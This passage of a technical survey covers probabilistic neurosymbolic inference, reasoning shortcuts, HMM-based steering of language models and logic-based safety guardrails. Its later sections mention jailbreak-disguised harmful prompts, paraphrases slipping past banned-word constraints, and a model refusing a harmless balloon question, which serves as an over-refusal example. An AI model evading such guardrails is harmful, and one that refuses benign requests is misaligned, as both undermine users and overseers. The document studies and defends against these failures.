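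XLOG, a logic programming engine for GPUs, also checks each compiled circuit against its formula before using it. In *XLOG*, Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) trained it on digit addition with 512 images. The first pass through the data took 71.7 seconds, including compilation and checking, and later passes took 0.25 seconds each. In a separate test on chains of uncertain links, the check accounted for about 99% of the compilation time. With 20,000 training images, XLOG reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for Scallop, a system that keeps only some of the proofs. On five small programs, XLOG gave the same answers as ProbLog2 but took 45 to 100 times as long, so it makes sense mainly for circuits reused many times.

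Compilation is impossible if the circuit does not fit in memory. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the circuit. Its algorithm fixes one variable at a time and uses an "oracle", a piece of code that encodes the rules, to check whether the values fixed so far settle the answer. If they do, the algorithm counts or discards all the remaining combinations at once. Otherwise it fixes another variable.

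The search can stop early and still give guaranteed bounds. The lower bound is the probability already shown to produce the event, and the upper bound adds everything still undecided. On the missed hazard, the bounds develop like this:

| After considering | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| No hazard | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hazard, power failed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 |
| Hazard, power on, detector 1 works | 10⁻⁵ | 5.095 × 10⁻⁴ |
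| Hazard, power on, detector 1 faulty | 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵ |

An engineer who only had to show that the probability of a miss is below 10⁻³ could stop after the fourth row. These bounds always hold for the model, whereas ApproxMC's have a small chance of being wrong.

Valentin and colleagues compared methods on sums of two numbers with several handwritten digits each. The table gives accuracy and reasoning time per training example:

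| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | Timed out |
| DPNL, with a time limit | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| A-NeSI, a learned approximation | 88.5%, 0.03 s | 78.0%, 0.02 s | 59.3%, 0.02 s | 70.2%, 0.01 s |

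All methods were trained for longer on eight digits, and the 72.3% result had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. A-NeSI, which trains a second network to predict the result of inference, also does much better with more training. It reached a reported 92.6% on four digits after 100 passes through the data.

Exact inference on these sums is also easier than the timeouts suggest. An exact algorithm can add from right to left, as schoolchildren do, and track only the probability that each carry is 0 or 1, like a hidden Markov model with two states. For each carry and each value of one digit, the known sum fixes the other digit, so each position takes 20 terms and adding two eight-digit numbers takes 160. The DPNL search had up to 10¹⁶ combinations to consider. The benchmark therefore tests how well general methods perform without being given this structure, and is weak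 evidence of how hard exact inference on this problem has to be.

Checking from a picture whether a completed 4 × 4 Sudoku is valid offers no such shortcut. Exact DPNL was 91% accurate on this task after about 45 minutes of training. On 9 × 9 grids, which have 10⁸¹ possible readings, exact search timed out. With a time limit and a network that could already read digits, DPNL reached 75.7% accuracy, and A-NeSI reached 72.3% from the same starting point. Guessing would give about 50%.

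On a leaf classification task with only 120 combinations of features, DPNL reached 80.8% accuracy in about 10 minutes, while DeepProbLog reached 43.3% in an hour. Both compute the same probabilities exactly, so the difference in accuracy must come from something other than inference, perhaps the training settings.

### Approximate gradients

Training needs gradients more than probabilities, and one might hope that these are easier to approximate. In general they aren't. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, start from the fact that the derivative of a weighted count with respect to the probability of $x$ is the difference of two weighted counts:

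$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)}{\partial w(x)} = \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid x) - \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \mid \neg x).$$

For the power failure in the missed hazard, this is 0.01 − 0.000025 = 0.009975, as before. Computing gradients exactly is therefore as hard as counting, and approximating them with a bounded relative error is NP-hard.

The usual way around this is to sample facts from the network's probabilities and see which samples satisfy the formula. Early in training, almost none do. If an untrained network gives every digit probability 0.1, two four-digit numbers read from eight images will add up to 3,916 in about one of every 25,500 samples. Maene and colleagues found that sampled gradients were useless for the first 700 or so training steps on this task and then quickly became accurate, because a confident network makes one explanation far more likely than the rest. They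 prove that this happens in general, but that on large problems the network may first have to get nearly every fact right.

Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only assignments that satisfy the formula. In about 28.6% of missed hazards the power has failed, so the estimated derivative of $\log P$ with respect to the power failure rate is

$$\frac{0.286}{0.001} - \frac{0.714}{0.999} \approx 285,$$

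which matches the exact value, 0.009975 / (3.4975 × 10⁻⁵). A hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate, far fewer than ordinary simulation needs. Drawing such samples is NP-hard in the worst case, although SAT solvers often manage it.

Other methods give up guarantees for speed. The product t-norm, from fuzzy logic, treats the clauses of a formula as independent. For the missed hazard it returns 0.01 × 0.05095², or about 2.60 × 10⁻⁵, which repeats the mistake of the analyst who ignored the shared power supply. Methods that keep only the best $k$ explanations return a lower bound. With $k = 1$ the answer is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which includes the case of two faulty detectors but omits the power failure.

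Maene and colleagues measured how closely approximate gradients point in the same direction as exact ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The formulas came from the Model Counting Competition and from a set of traffic rules for self-driving cars:

| Method | 2021 formulas | 2022 formulas | 2023 formulas | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
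| Product t-norm | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, which samples values between 0 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary sampling, 10,000 samples | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On 33 easier formulas, none of the fast approximate methods tested could reliably raise the probability that the formula holds, although exact solvers handle all 33 easily. The comparison favours exact methods because it includes only formulas that they can solve. It shows that an engineer should try exact inference first, but it doesn't show that approximation fails on formulas that exact solvers can't handle.

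Training also tolerates some error in inference if the error is controlled. On four-digit sums, Valentin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to that of exact inference until the permitted relative error reached about 40%, then collapsed.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Exact inference cannot tell whether the network's facts mean what their names suggest. Suppose a network reads two images, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets all the labels right. This is a *reasoning shortcut*. Formally, if the program $\beta$ turns concepts $c$ into a label, a shortcut is a way $\alpha$ of confusing the concepts that never changes the label in the training data:

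$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c).$$

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 networks on this task. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits. The training data give no reason to prefer either reading, so this is about what one would expect from tossing coins.

Digit addition does not have this problem if the training data include pairs of equal digits. If a network reads digit $a$ as $\alpha(a)$, a pair of $a$'s has the right sum only if $2\alpha(a) = 2a$, so $\alpha(a) = a$. But a small change to the task brings the problem back. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) consider three images where the only supervision is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this by reading every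 image as 0.

A network that has confused two concepts can cause harm when another program uses them. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights, which works as long as it must stop for both. An emergency vehicle that reuses the network and is allowed to cross red lights will drive at pedestrians. Similarly, a network trained to read the state of the two detectors from one photograph, with only "missed" or "not missed" as the label, may confuse detector 1 with detector 2. The probability of a miss will still be right, but a technician who uses the network to find the faulty detector will repair the wrong one.

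Engineers can look for some shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the constraints, such as exclusive-or treating 0 and 1 alike. It also shows that ruling out simple swaps is not enough, because longer cycles can survive, in which one concept replaces a second, the second replaces a third, and so on. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines how many alternative readings in real neurosymbolic rules such symmetries can explain, and how hard this is to decide.

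The most reliable remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the exclusive-or task, a single labelled digit would be enough to distinguish the two readings. Labels for realistic concepts can be expensive, so researchers have also looked for other remedies. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each network output to one logical fact and report significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the handwritten digit tasks. When the data and rules fit two readings equally well, a method of this kind can help only if it also assumes something about which reading is right.

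### The independence assumption

If the data do not determine which reading is right, a system should at least be uncertain. For two images of different digits, it should give "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" a probability of 0.5 each. But most neurosymbolic systems have the network predict each fact independently, given the input, because this makes inference much faster. An independent model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each image gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including 00 and 11, so it predicts the label no better than chance. To get the label right, it has to commit to one reading, and it will be just as confident when that reading is wrong.

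van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that semantic loss has this effect for every constraint. An independent model avoids all forbidden outputs only if the facts it is certain of are enough, on their own, to satisfy the constraint. On the control panel, it must be certain either that the power is on or that detector 1 is registering nothing, even if the photograph is too blurred to show either. The good solutions can also be cut off from each other, as in digit addition, which makes training harder.

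Critics replied that this analysis does not reflect how people normally use neurosymbolic systems. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) answer that the critics' test problem contained no shortcuts, so assuming independence could do no harm there. That seems right, but it also limits the claim, because an independent model can represent the truth when the input determines every fact and the labels rule out every shortcut. The independence assumption causes problems when the input leaves some facts hidden or the labels fit several interpretations.

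There are several ways to relax it:

- **Average several networks.** If one network has learned each reading of the digits, their average gives both combinations a probability of 0.5. A method called BEARS trains an ensemble for this purpose.
- **Predict combinations.** Van Krieken and colleagues gave a network four outputs, one for each pair of digits, and trained it to spread its probability evenly over the pairs that fit the label. It learned both the labels and the right uncertainty.
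- **Add a shared cause to the program.** DeepProbLog's basic facts are independent, but its rules can make other facts depend on them, just as the power supply links the detectors. Marra and colleagues therefore call independence a modelling choice, not a limit of the language.
- **Use a semantic layer.** If the control-panel network outputs 0.9 for both facts, excluding the impossible combination leaves 0.474 for each fact alone and 0.053 for neither, which is close to an even split.

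The even spread used in the second of these experiments would be a poor choice for digit addition. For a 3 and a 5, it would train the network to assign a probability of 1/9 to each of the nine pairs that add up to 8, even though the full set of labels is enough to identify the digits. A researcher has to know whether the full set of labels leaves the answer ambiguous before training a network to spread probability evenly.

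### Language models that write the program

In all these systems, a person writes the rules. A language model can instead read a problem in ordinary text, write a probabilistic program for it, and pass the program to an exact solver. Marra and colleagues note that language models already use solvers and proof checkers in this way to solve problems they could not solve alone.

This removes arithmetic mistakes, but the program may not describe the problem. Suppose a user describes the two detectors and their shared power supply, and the model writes

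```
0.001::power_failure(D) :- detector(D).
catches(D) :- hazard, works(D), \+ power_failure(D).
```

The `D` in the first line gives each detector its own power supply, so the solver returns 2.60 × 10⁻⁵, the same 26% underestimate as before. The program still looks reasonable and runs without an error.

The solver has no access to the user's text, so it cannot check whether the program matches it. Because a wrong program can still give the right answer to one question, an error rate for such a system should count wrong programs as well as wrong answers.

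Further queries can expose some of these mistakes. The user knows that one power failure silences both detectors, so the probability that both lose power should be 0.001. The program above gives 10⁻⁶. Exact inference makes such checks quick and free of sampling noise, but someone still has to think of the right query.

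## Steering language models with a tractable surrogate

Exact inference can also guide a language model as it generates text. Suppose a text must contain a certain phrase or fit into 20 words. Including this requirement in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's output will meet it. Steering methods adjust the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) so that the finished text meets the constraint.

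### The sum over continuations

Let $x_{<t}$ be the text so far and $\alpha$ the constraint. By Bayes' rule, the right distribution for the next token $x_t$ is

$$p_{\text{lm}}(x_t \mid \alpha, x_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{lm}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t})\; p_{\text{lm}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The language model computes the last factor at every step anyway. The one before it is the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint, which is a sum over all continuations up to the maximum length $n$:

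$$p_{\text{lm}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}\,:\;x_{1:n} \text{ satisfies } \alpha} p_{\text{lm}}(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}).$$

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations when 20 tokens remain. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can sum their probabilities state by state, but a general language model cannot.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, therefore take this probability from an HMM that imitates the language model. Their method, GeLaTo, uses the rule

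$$p(x_t \mid \alpha, x_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{hmm}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t})\; p_{\text{lm}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The HMM writes much worse text than the language model, but it only has to estimate the chance of meeting the constraint. GeLaTo's derivation assumes that the HMM, if restricted to its fluent sentences, would be close to the language model, and that fluency and the constraint are independent given the text so far. The second assumption fails if the language model has already learned to follow the constraint given in its prompt, so in that case GeLaTo uses a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities.

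GeLaTo handles only keywords, but Ctrl-G handles any constraint that a finite automaton can check (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*).

### The algorithm

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and updates its state with each token. It accepts a text if the last token leaves it in an accepting state. Three states are enough to check for the phrase "gets cold": nothing matched yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. An automaton that combines two constraints can use pairs of the original states as its states. Checking for five one-word keywords in any order takes $2^5 = 32$ states.

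Ctrl-G works in five steps:

1. **Sample text from the language model.** For TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues drew 5 million samples.
2. **Fit an HMM to the samples.** Expectation-maximisation does this, as for other circuits. The HMM for TULU2 has 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Neither of these first two steps involves the constraint, so one HMM serves for all constraints.
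3. **Write the constraint as an automaton.**
4. **Run a backward recursion.** Let $B_t(z, s)$ be the probability that the automaton ends in an accepting state if, after $t$ tokens, the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton in state $s$. At the end, $B_n(z, s)$ is 1 if $s$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. Before that,

$$B_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{s'} B_{t+1}(z', s') \sum_{x\,:\;s \to s'} p(x \mid z'),$$

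where the last sum runs over the tokens that move the automaton from $s$ to $s'$.

5. **Reweight each token while writing.** If $s_t$ is the automaton's state after a candidate token, then

$$p_{\text{hmm}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\le t})\, B_t(z, s_t).$$

The recursion amounts to multiplying two compatible circuits, since the HMM and the automaton both split off one token at a time. Its results do not depend on the text, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every text with the same constraint.

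### A case with two hidden states

Suppose a language model writes three-word maintenance notes using only the words "power", "fuse" and "lens", and each note must contain "power". The HMM has two states, electrical and optical. The electrical state produces "power" or "fuse" with probability 0.5 each, and the optical state produces "power" with probability 0.1 and "lens" with probability 0.9. The HMM stays in the same state from one word to the next with probability 0.8.

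Once "power" has appeared, the probability of success is 1. Until then, the recursion gives:

| Words written | Electrical | Optical |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.352 |

For example, 0.42 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1. If the first word is "fuse", the HMM must be in the electrical state, and if it is "lens", in the optical one. The reweighting for the first word is therefore:

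| First word | Language model | Chance of success | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.201 |
| fuse | 0.3 | 0.620 | 0.186 | 0.374 |
| lens | 0.6 | 0.352 | 0.211 | 0.424 |

"Lens" becomes less likely well before the note runs out of room for "power".

### Cost

For an automaton with $m$ edges and an HMM with $h$ states, writing $n$ tokens takes time proportional to

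$$n\,m\,h^2.$$

An edge here joins two automaton states and can stand for thousands of tokens. With 32 tokens, 900 edges and 32,768 hidden states, the product of the tokens, the edges and the square of the hidden states is about 3 × 10¹³. The extra time per token does not grow with the length of the text, but the language model's own time per token does, so the language model takes most of the time for long texts. GeLaTo's older algorithm takes time exponential in the number of keywords.

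Computation also grows with the vocabulary size $V$, because scoring every candidate token takes about $hV$ multiplications at each step, or more than 400 million for 4,096 hidden states and a vocabulary of 100,000. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) cuts the arithmetic about 13-fold by keeping only the 200 most likely of 4,096 hidden states at each step, while retaining over 98% of the full model's performance.

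### Meeting the constraint is not the same as sampling correctly

The finished text meets the constraint with certainty. If the HMM gives an unfinished text a positive chance of success, at least one next token keeps that chance positive, and the rule never picks a token that reduces it to zero. When the text ends, there is nothing left to sum over and the chance is either 0 or 1, so it must be 1. This argument doesn't require the HMM to be accurate, but it does have conditions:

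- The automaton has to express the intended constraint in tokens. A tokeniser can often split the same word in several ways, and an automaton that bans the word has to cover all of them.
- The constraint must be achievable within the maximum length, and the HMM must give it a positive probability at the start.
- At every step, the language model must give a positive probability to some token that the HMM allows. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens, and doing this before the reweighting could remove the only acceptable ones.

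The *distribution* of the finished texts only approximates the language model's own distribution given the constraint. Suppose that after "lens" the language model would write "power" only 20% of the time, not 35.2%. The correct probability of starting with "lens" would then be 0.295, but the steered model would still use 0.424. Every note would contain "power", but too many would begin with "lens".

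Ctrl-G's main test shows how useful it can be to guarantee that a model's output meets set constraints. TULU2 continued 400 story passages and filled gaps in 400 others, usually with required phrases, a word limit or both. With Ctrl-G steering it, TULU2 met the constraints every time. GPT-4, which was given the constraints as instructions, met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of gaps. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, scored GPT-4 higher on continuations (4.40 out of 5, against 4.08) and Ctrl-G higher on gap-filling (3.67 against 3.44). GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models probably follow such instructions much better.

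Deng and colleagues found that Ctrl-G can distort a language model's distribution enough to make its answers much less accurate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B school mathematics problems and required a fixed phrase before the answer. With a prompt alone, 96.3% of responses had the right format and 82.3% of answers were correct. With Ctrl-G, every response had the right format, but only 61.6% of answers were correct. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the HMM, which had learned from text that Llama wrote without any instructions. Their own method, DECO-G, fits the HMM to over a million responses to instructions and leaves the format out of the prompt. With DECO-G, 85.2% of answers were correct and every response had the right format. On two Qwen models, Ctrl-G changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the language model.

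A better surrogate usually leads to better text. When Zhang and colleagues used GeLaTo to steer GPT-2 with HMMs saved at successive stages of training, sentence quality rose with the HMM's likelihood.

### Token masking and sequential Monte Carlo

Token masking enforces a constraint more simply, by removing every token that would make success impossible and leaving the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Ctrl-G would do the same if the HMM's chance of success were replaced by 1 whenever it was positive. Masking guarantees the constraint as Ctrl-G does, with much less computation, but it doesn't favor tokens that make success more likely. In the maintenance notes, it would leave the probabilities of the first two words unchanged and force "power" in as the third if it had not yet appeared.

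Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". But masking can do better than steering when the surrogate is poor. In the mathematics test with Llama, the masking tool Outlines got 81.3% of answers right, almost 20 percentage points more than Ctrl-G.

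Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts in parallel, weights each by how promising it looks, and periodically copies the best and drops the worst. As the number of texts grows, their distribution approaches the language model's own conditional distribution. Steering with a fixed, imperfect HMM does not converge in this way. Zhang and colleagues object that such Monte Carlo methods have no guaranteed rate of convergence and often have high variance.

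The two approaches can be combined. If a program draws many steered texts and weights each one by

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{lm}}(x_{1:n})}{p_{\text{steered}}(x_{1:n})},$$

the weights correct for the HMM's errors, provided that steering can produce every acceptable text. Both probabilities are products of known next-token probabilities, so $w$ is easy to compute. As with any importance sampling, the correction needs an enormous number of samples if the weights are very uneven.

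### Soft attributes

An automaton either accepts a text or rejects it, but toxicity and tone are matters of degree. TRACE, from Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, replaces the automaton with a classifier that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

$$p(s \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_i w(x_i).$$

Here $s$ is the desired attribute, such as being non-toxic. A product over tokens fits into the backward recursion, which now computes the expected product of the remaining weights:

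$$E_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\, E_{t+1}(z') \sum_x p(x \mid z')\, w(x), \qquad E_n(z) = 1.$$

Fitting the weights for a new attribute takes about ten seconds or less. TRACE learned to imitate 76 fictional and historical characters in about three seconds each, from roughly 300 examples per character. To steer toward two attributes at once, such as political and non-toxic, one multiplies their weights. Steering slows text generation by about 10%.

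HMMs lose much of their context, as the copying example showed, and this limits both TRACE and Ctrl-G. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an HMM's predictions for the next words after "they fired the coach after just one" barely change when "coach" is replaced with "employee". Their method, LTLA, keeps the HMM for the continuation but uses the language model to set its starting state. A small trained layer turns the language model's embedding of the text, the list of numbers that represents it internally, into probabilities for the hidden states. The HMM's parameters stay fixed, so the results of the backward recursion can still be reused.

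LTLA lowers perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 10–15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token. Generating text is 14% slower than with the language model alone. The hidden state can still carry at most $\log_2 h$ bits about the past.

Both methods have been compared on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from GPT-2 large. For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations, and Google's Perspective service scores their toxicity from 0 to 1. DPO, the comparison method, retrains the language model on pairs of better and worse texts.

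| Method | Average of the highest score per prompt | Prompts with any score above 0.5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 |

DPO achieves low perplexity but produces less varied text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues highlight a fall in "average toxicity" from 0.254 to 0.015, but these figures match the third column, which gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the plain HMM, since TRACE had already reached 0.016 with it.

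LTLA's advantage on keyword constraints is modest too. On a benchmark where models must write sentences containing given words, the plain HMM scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences. LTLA scored 31.1 in its default form and 32.0 with an extra Transformer layer. Ctrl-G had reached 32.1 in 2024 with a plain HMM of 32,768 states.

### Grammars

JSON, SQL and most programming languages allow brackets nested to any depth, which a finite automaton cannot track. Context-free grammars describe such languages. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, July 2026) presents PASTA-G, which uses a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. The automaton puts each opening bracket on the stack and removes it when it reaches the matching closing bracket.

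The stack could hold exponentially many different contents, but the algorithm needs to consider only one symbol at a time. The top symbol has to disappear after some number of tokens $u$, and the rest of the stack in the tokens that remain, so the algorithm sums over $u$. Suppose every token is "(" or ")" with probability 1/2, and let $R(u)$ be the probability that one open bracket closes after exactly $u$ tokens. Then $R(1) = 1/2$ and $R(3) = 1/2 \times R(1)^2 = 1/8$. Two open brackets both close after exactly four tokens with probability

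$$R(1)R(3) + R(3)R(1) = 1/8.$$

With an HMM, the algorithm also sums over the hidden state at the moment when the top stack symbol disappears, so it stores a number for every *pair* of hidden states and every length. With 4,096 hidden states and 100 tokens, that is 1.7 billion numbers, even for a grammar with one automaton state and one stack symbol.

Scribner and colleagues found that PASTA-G gave the same answers as brute-force sums on random two-state HMMs and texts of up to ten tokens. They also report that the computation Ctrl-G needs grows exponentially on nested brackets, while PASTA-G's time for a query grows only quadratically. But their test used one kind of bracket, for which an automaton only has to count the current depth, so a better encoding would have avoided the exponential growth. PASTA-G has a real advantage with two or more kinds of bracket, because a finite automaton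 then has to track the order of the open brackets.

Scribner and colleagues have not yet steered a language model with it. One obstacle is that a language model's tokens do not line up with a grammar's symbols. A single token may contain a bracket and part of the next word. They acknowledge that a sequential Monte Carlo system from 2025 already achieves impressive results with grammars on real code and data.

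### Steering during training

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, so training cannot reinforce a strategy the model never tries. Ctrl-R, from *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), uses Ctrl-G to make the model try more strategies. For each attempt, Ctrl-R picks a type of reasoning and requires the attempt to include one of a few phrases associated with it, such as "working backwards" or "look for a pattern".

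Because the steered attempts do not come from the model's own distribution, Ctrl-R multiplies the training signal from each by $w^\beta$, where $w$ is the ratio defined above. Setting $\beta = 1$ applies the full correction, and $\beta = 0$ applies none. The best results came from $\beta = 0.2$, which scales the signal to about 40% of full strength when $w = 0.01$ and to 1% when $w = 10^{-10}$.

Ctrl-R averaged 56.3% across six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training. With Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 33.9%, compared with 32.6%. Setting $\beta$ to either 0 or 1 with the smaller model gave slightly worse results than ordinary training. Ctrl-R's gains are small, and each benchmark score is the best achieved by any saved version of the model, so every figure partly reflects luck.

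The attempts with the smallest weights again show that a text can meet its constraint and still be useless. In one, the model had to use a phrase about backtracking. It solved a geometry problem, gave the answer, and then wrote nonsense until it produced "Going back to the soldiers".

### How far the tests go

| Method | Constraint | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo | Keywords | GPT-2 large, 0.8 billion parameters |
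| Ctrl-G | Finite automata | TULU2, 7 billion |
| DECO-G | Output formats | Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, 8 billion |
| TRACE | Products of token weights | Gemma, 2 billion |
| LTLA | Automata and token weights | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion |
| Ctrl-R | Key phrases during training | Qwen3, 8 billion |
| PASTA-G | Context-free grammars | None |

Frontier models are far larger than any of these and write much longer texts. LTLA's experiments mostly used 32-token continuations, although the method also worked on 1,000-token texts with a lookahead of only 128 tokens. The hard guarantee would carry over to a larger model. It is unknown whether an HMM could approximate such a model well enough to preserve the quality of its answers, and Llama's loss of accuracy is a reason for doubt.

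### Can a safety property take this form?

Automata are well suited to safety properties that concern the form of a text. An automaton can keep a known password out of an output, require a warning in it, or restrict an AI agent to a list of approved commands. Such a list is safer than a list of forbidden commands because someone has considered every command the automaton accepts.

Zhang and colleagues note that a finite automaton can in principle express any property of texts of limited length, because there are only finitely many such texts. But the automaton could be enormous, and someone would first have to decide which texts are harmful.

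Banning words is a poor substitute for banning dangerous content. Suppose 1% of a model's answers give dangerous instructions using a banned word, and another 0.5% give them in other words. Conditioning on the ban removes the first group and rescales the rest, so the second group grows slightly, to 0.505%. Even perfect inference would give this result, because the paraphrases satisfy the constraint.

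Token weights are more flexible, but they cannot account for context. Since no weight exceeds 1, adding a word cannot raise a text's score. "You are not stupid" therefore cannot count as less toxic than "You are stupid", and "kill" gets the same weight in a threat as in an instruction to stop a computer program. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predict toxicity scores clearly better than products of weights do, confirming that toxicity does not fully factorise. Even so, TRACE reduced toxicity more than older steering methods that use neural classifiers but only approximate the sum over continuations.

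The toxicity results also depend on the judge. Perspective scores both the final outputs and the standard training data for such classifiers, so a method could do well by learning Perspective's mistakes. As a separate check, Weng and colleagues had a GPT-4 model rate Gemma's outputs for non-toxicity. TRACE raised the average rating from 4.39 to 4.69, about the same as DPO's 4.65.

A neural classifier that takes context into account would detect harm more accurately, but computing its expected score over all continuations is intractable, even with an HMM. Developers can still apply such a classifier to a finished text, which has no continuations to sum over.

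## Guardrails, shields and checks on whole systems

A guardrail is a program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and intervenes when they look harmful. Most guardrails are neural classifiers. In some newer ones, a neural network only estimates the probabilities of simple facts about a text, and exact probabilistic logic combines them into a verdict. Shields do a similar job for agents that learn by trial and error, and other exact methods check a system before deployment.

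### R²-Guard: rules with weights

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, start with existing classifiers. These estimate the probability $p_i$ that a text belongs to each of several categories, such as self-harm, and the probability that it is unsafe overall. Rules then link the categories. For example, instructions for self-harm imply self-harm, and self-harm implies unsafe. Each rule $R_j$ has a learned weight $w_j$. If $\mu$ is an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to every category and to "unsafe", its score is

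$$F(\mu) = \prod_i p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \times \exp\Big(\sum_{j\,:\,\mu \text{ satisfies } R_j} w_j\Big).$$

The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the assignments in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all assignments.

Suppose the classifiers give self-harm a probability of 0.8 but "unsafe" only 0.4. The only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 2.2, which multiplies the score of any assignment that satisfies it by about 9:

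| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the classifiers | From the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.4 | 9 | 2.88 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 | 9 | 0.72 |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.6 | 9 | 1.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.6 | 1 | 0.48 |

The text is unsafe with probability 3.60/5.16, or about 0.70. Applying the rule raises the classifier's estimate from 0.4 because the two original estimates conflict.

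With $n$ variables the sum has $2^n$ terms, so Kang and Li also built a faster version that sorts the categories into groups. It handles one group at a time and passes the updated probability of "unsafe" to the next. This gives the same answer as the full sum if no rule links categories in different groups. The faster version took 6% as long as the full sum and was about as accurate.

Kang and Li measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. R²-Guard averaged 0.869 across six benchmarks. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers, without any rules, gave 0.816, and Meta's LlamaGuard scored 0.772. The rules seem to help. R²-Guard also caught 98.7% of harmful prompts disguised by jailbreak attacks, compared with 74.7% for the version without rules. This result is harder to interpret because the test contained only harmful prompts,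 so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### PL-Guard: fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use a language model to judge the facts. The model reads a request and a draft answer, then gets a series of true-or-false questions, such as whether the answer is a refusal. PL-Guard doesn't ask for an explanation. It takes the probabilities $q_T$ and $q_F$ that the model gives to the next token being "True" or "False", and computes

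$$\hat p = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}.$$

These numbers become the probabilities of facts in a ProbLog program. In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the language model refused. The relevant part of the program amounts to:

```
0.867::refuses.
0.621::benign_context.
over_refusal :- refuses, benign_context.
```

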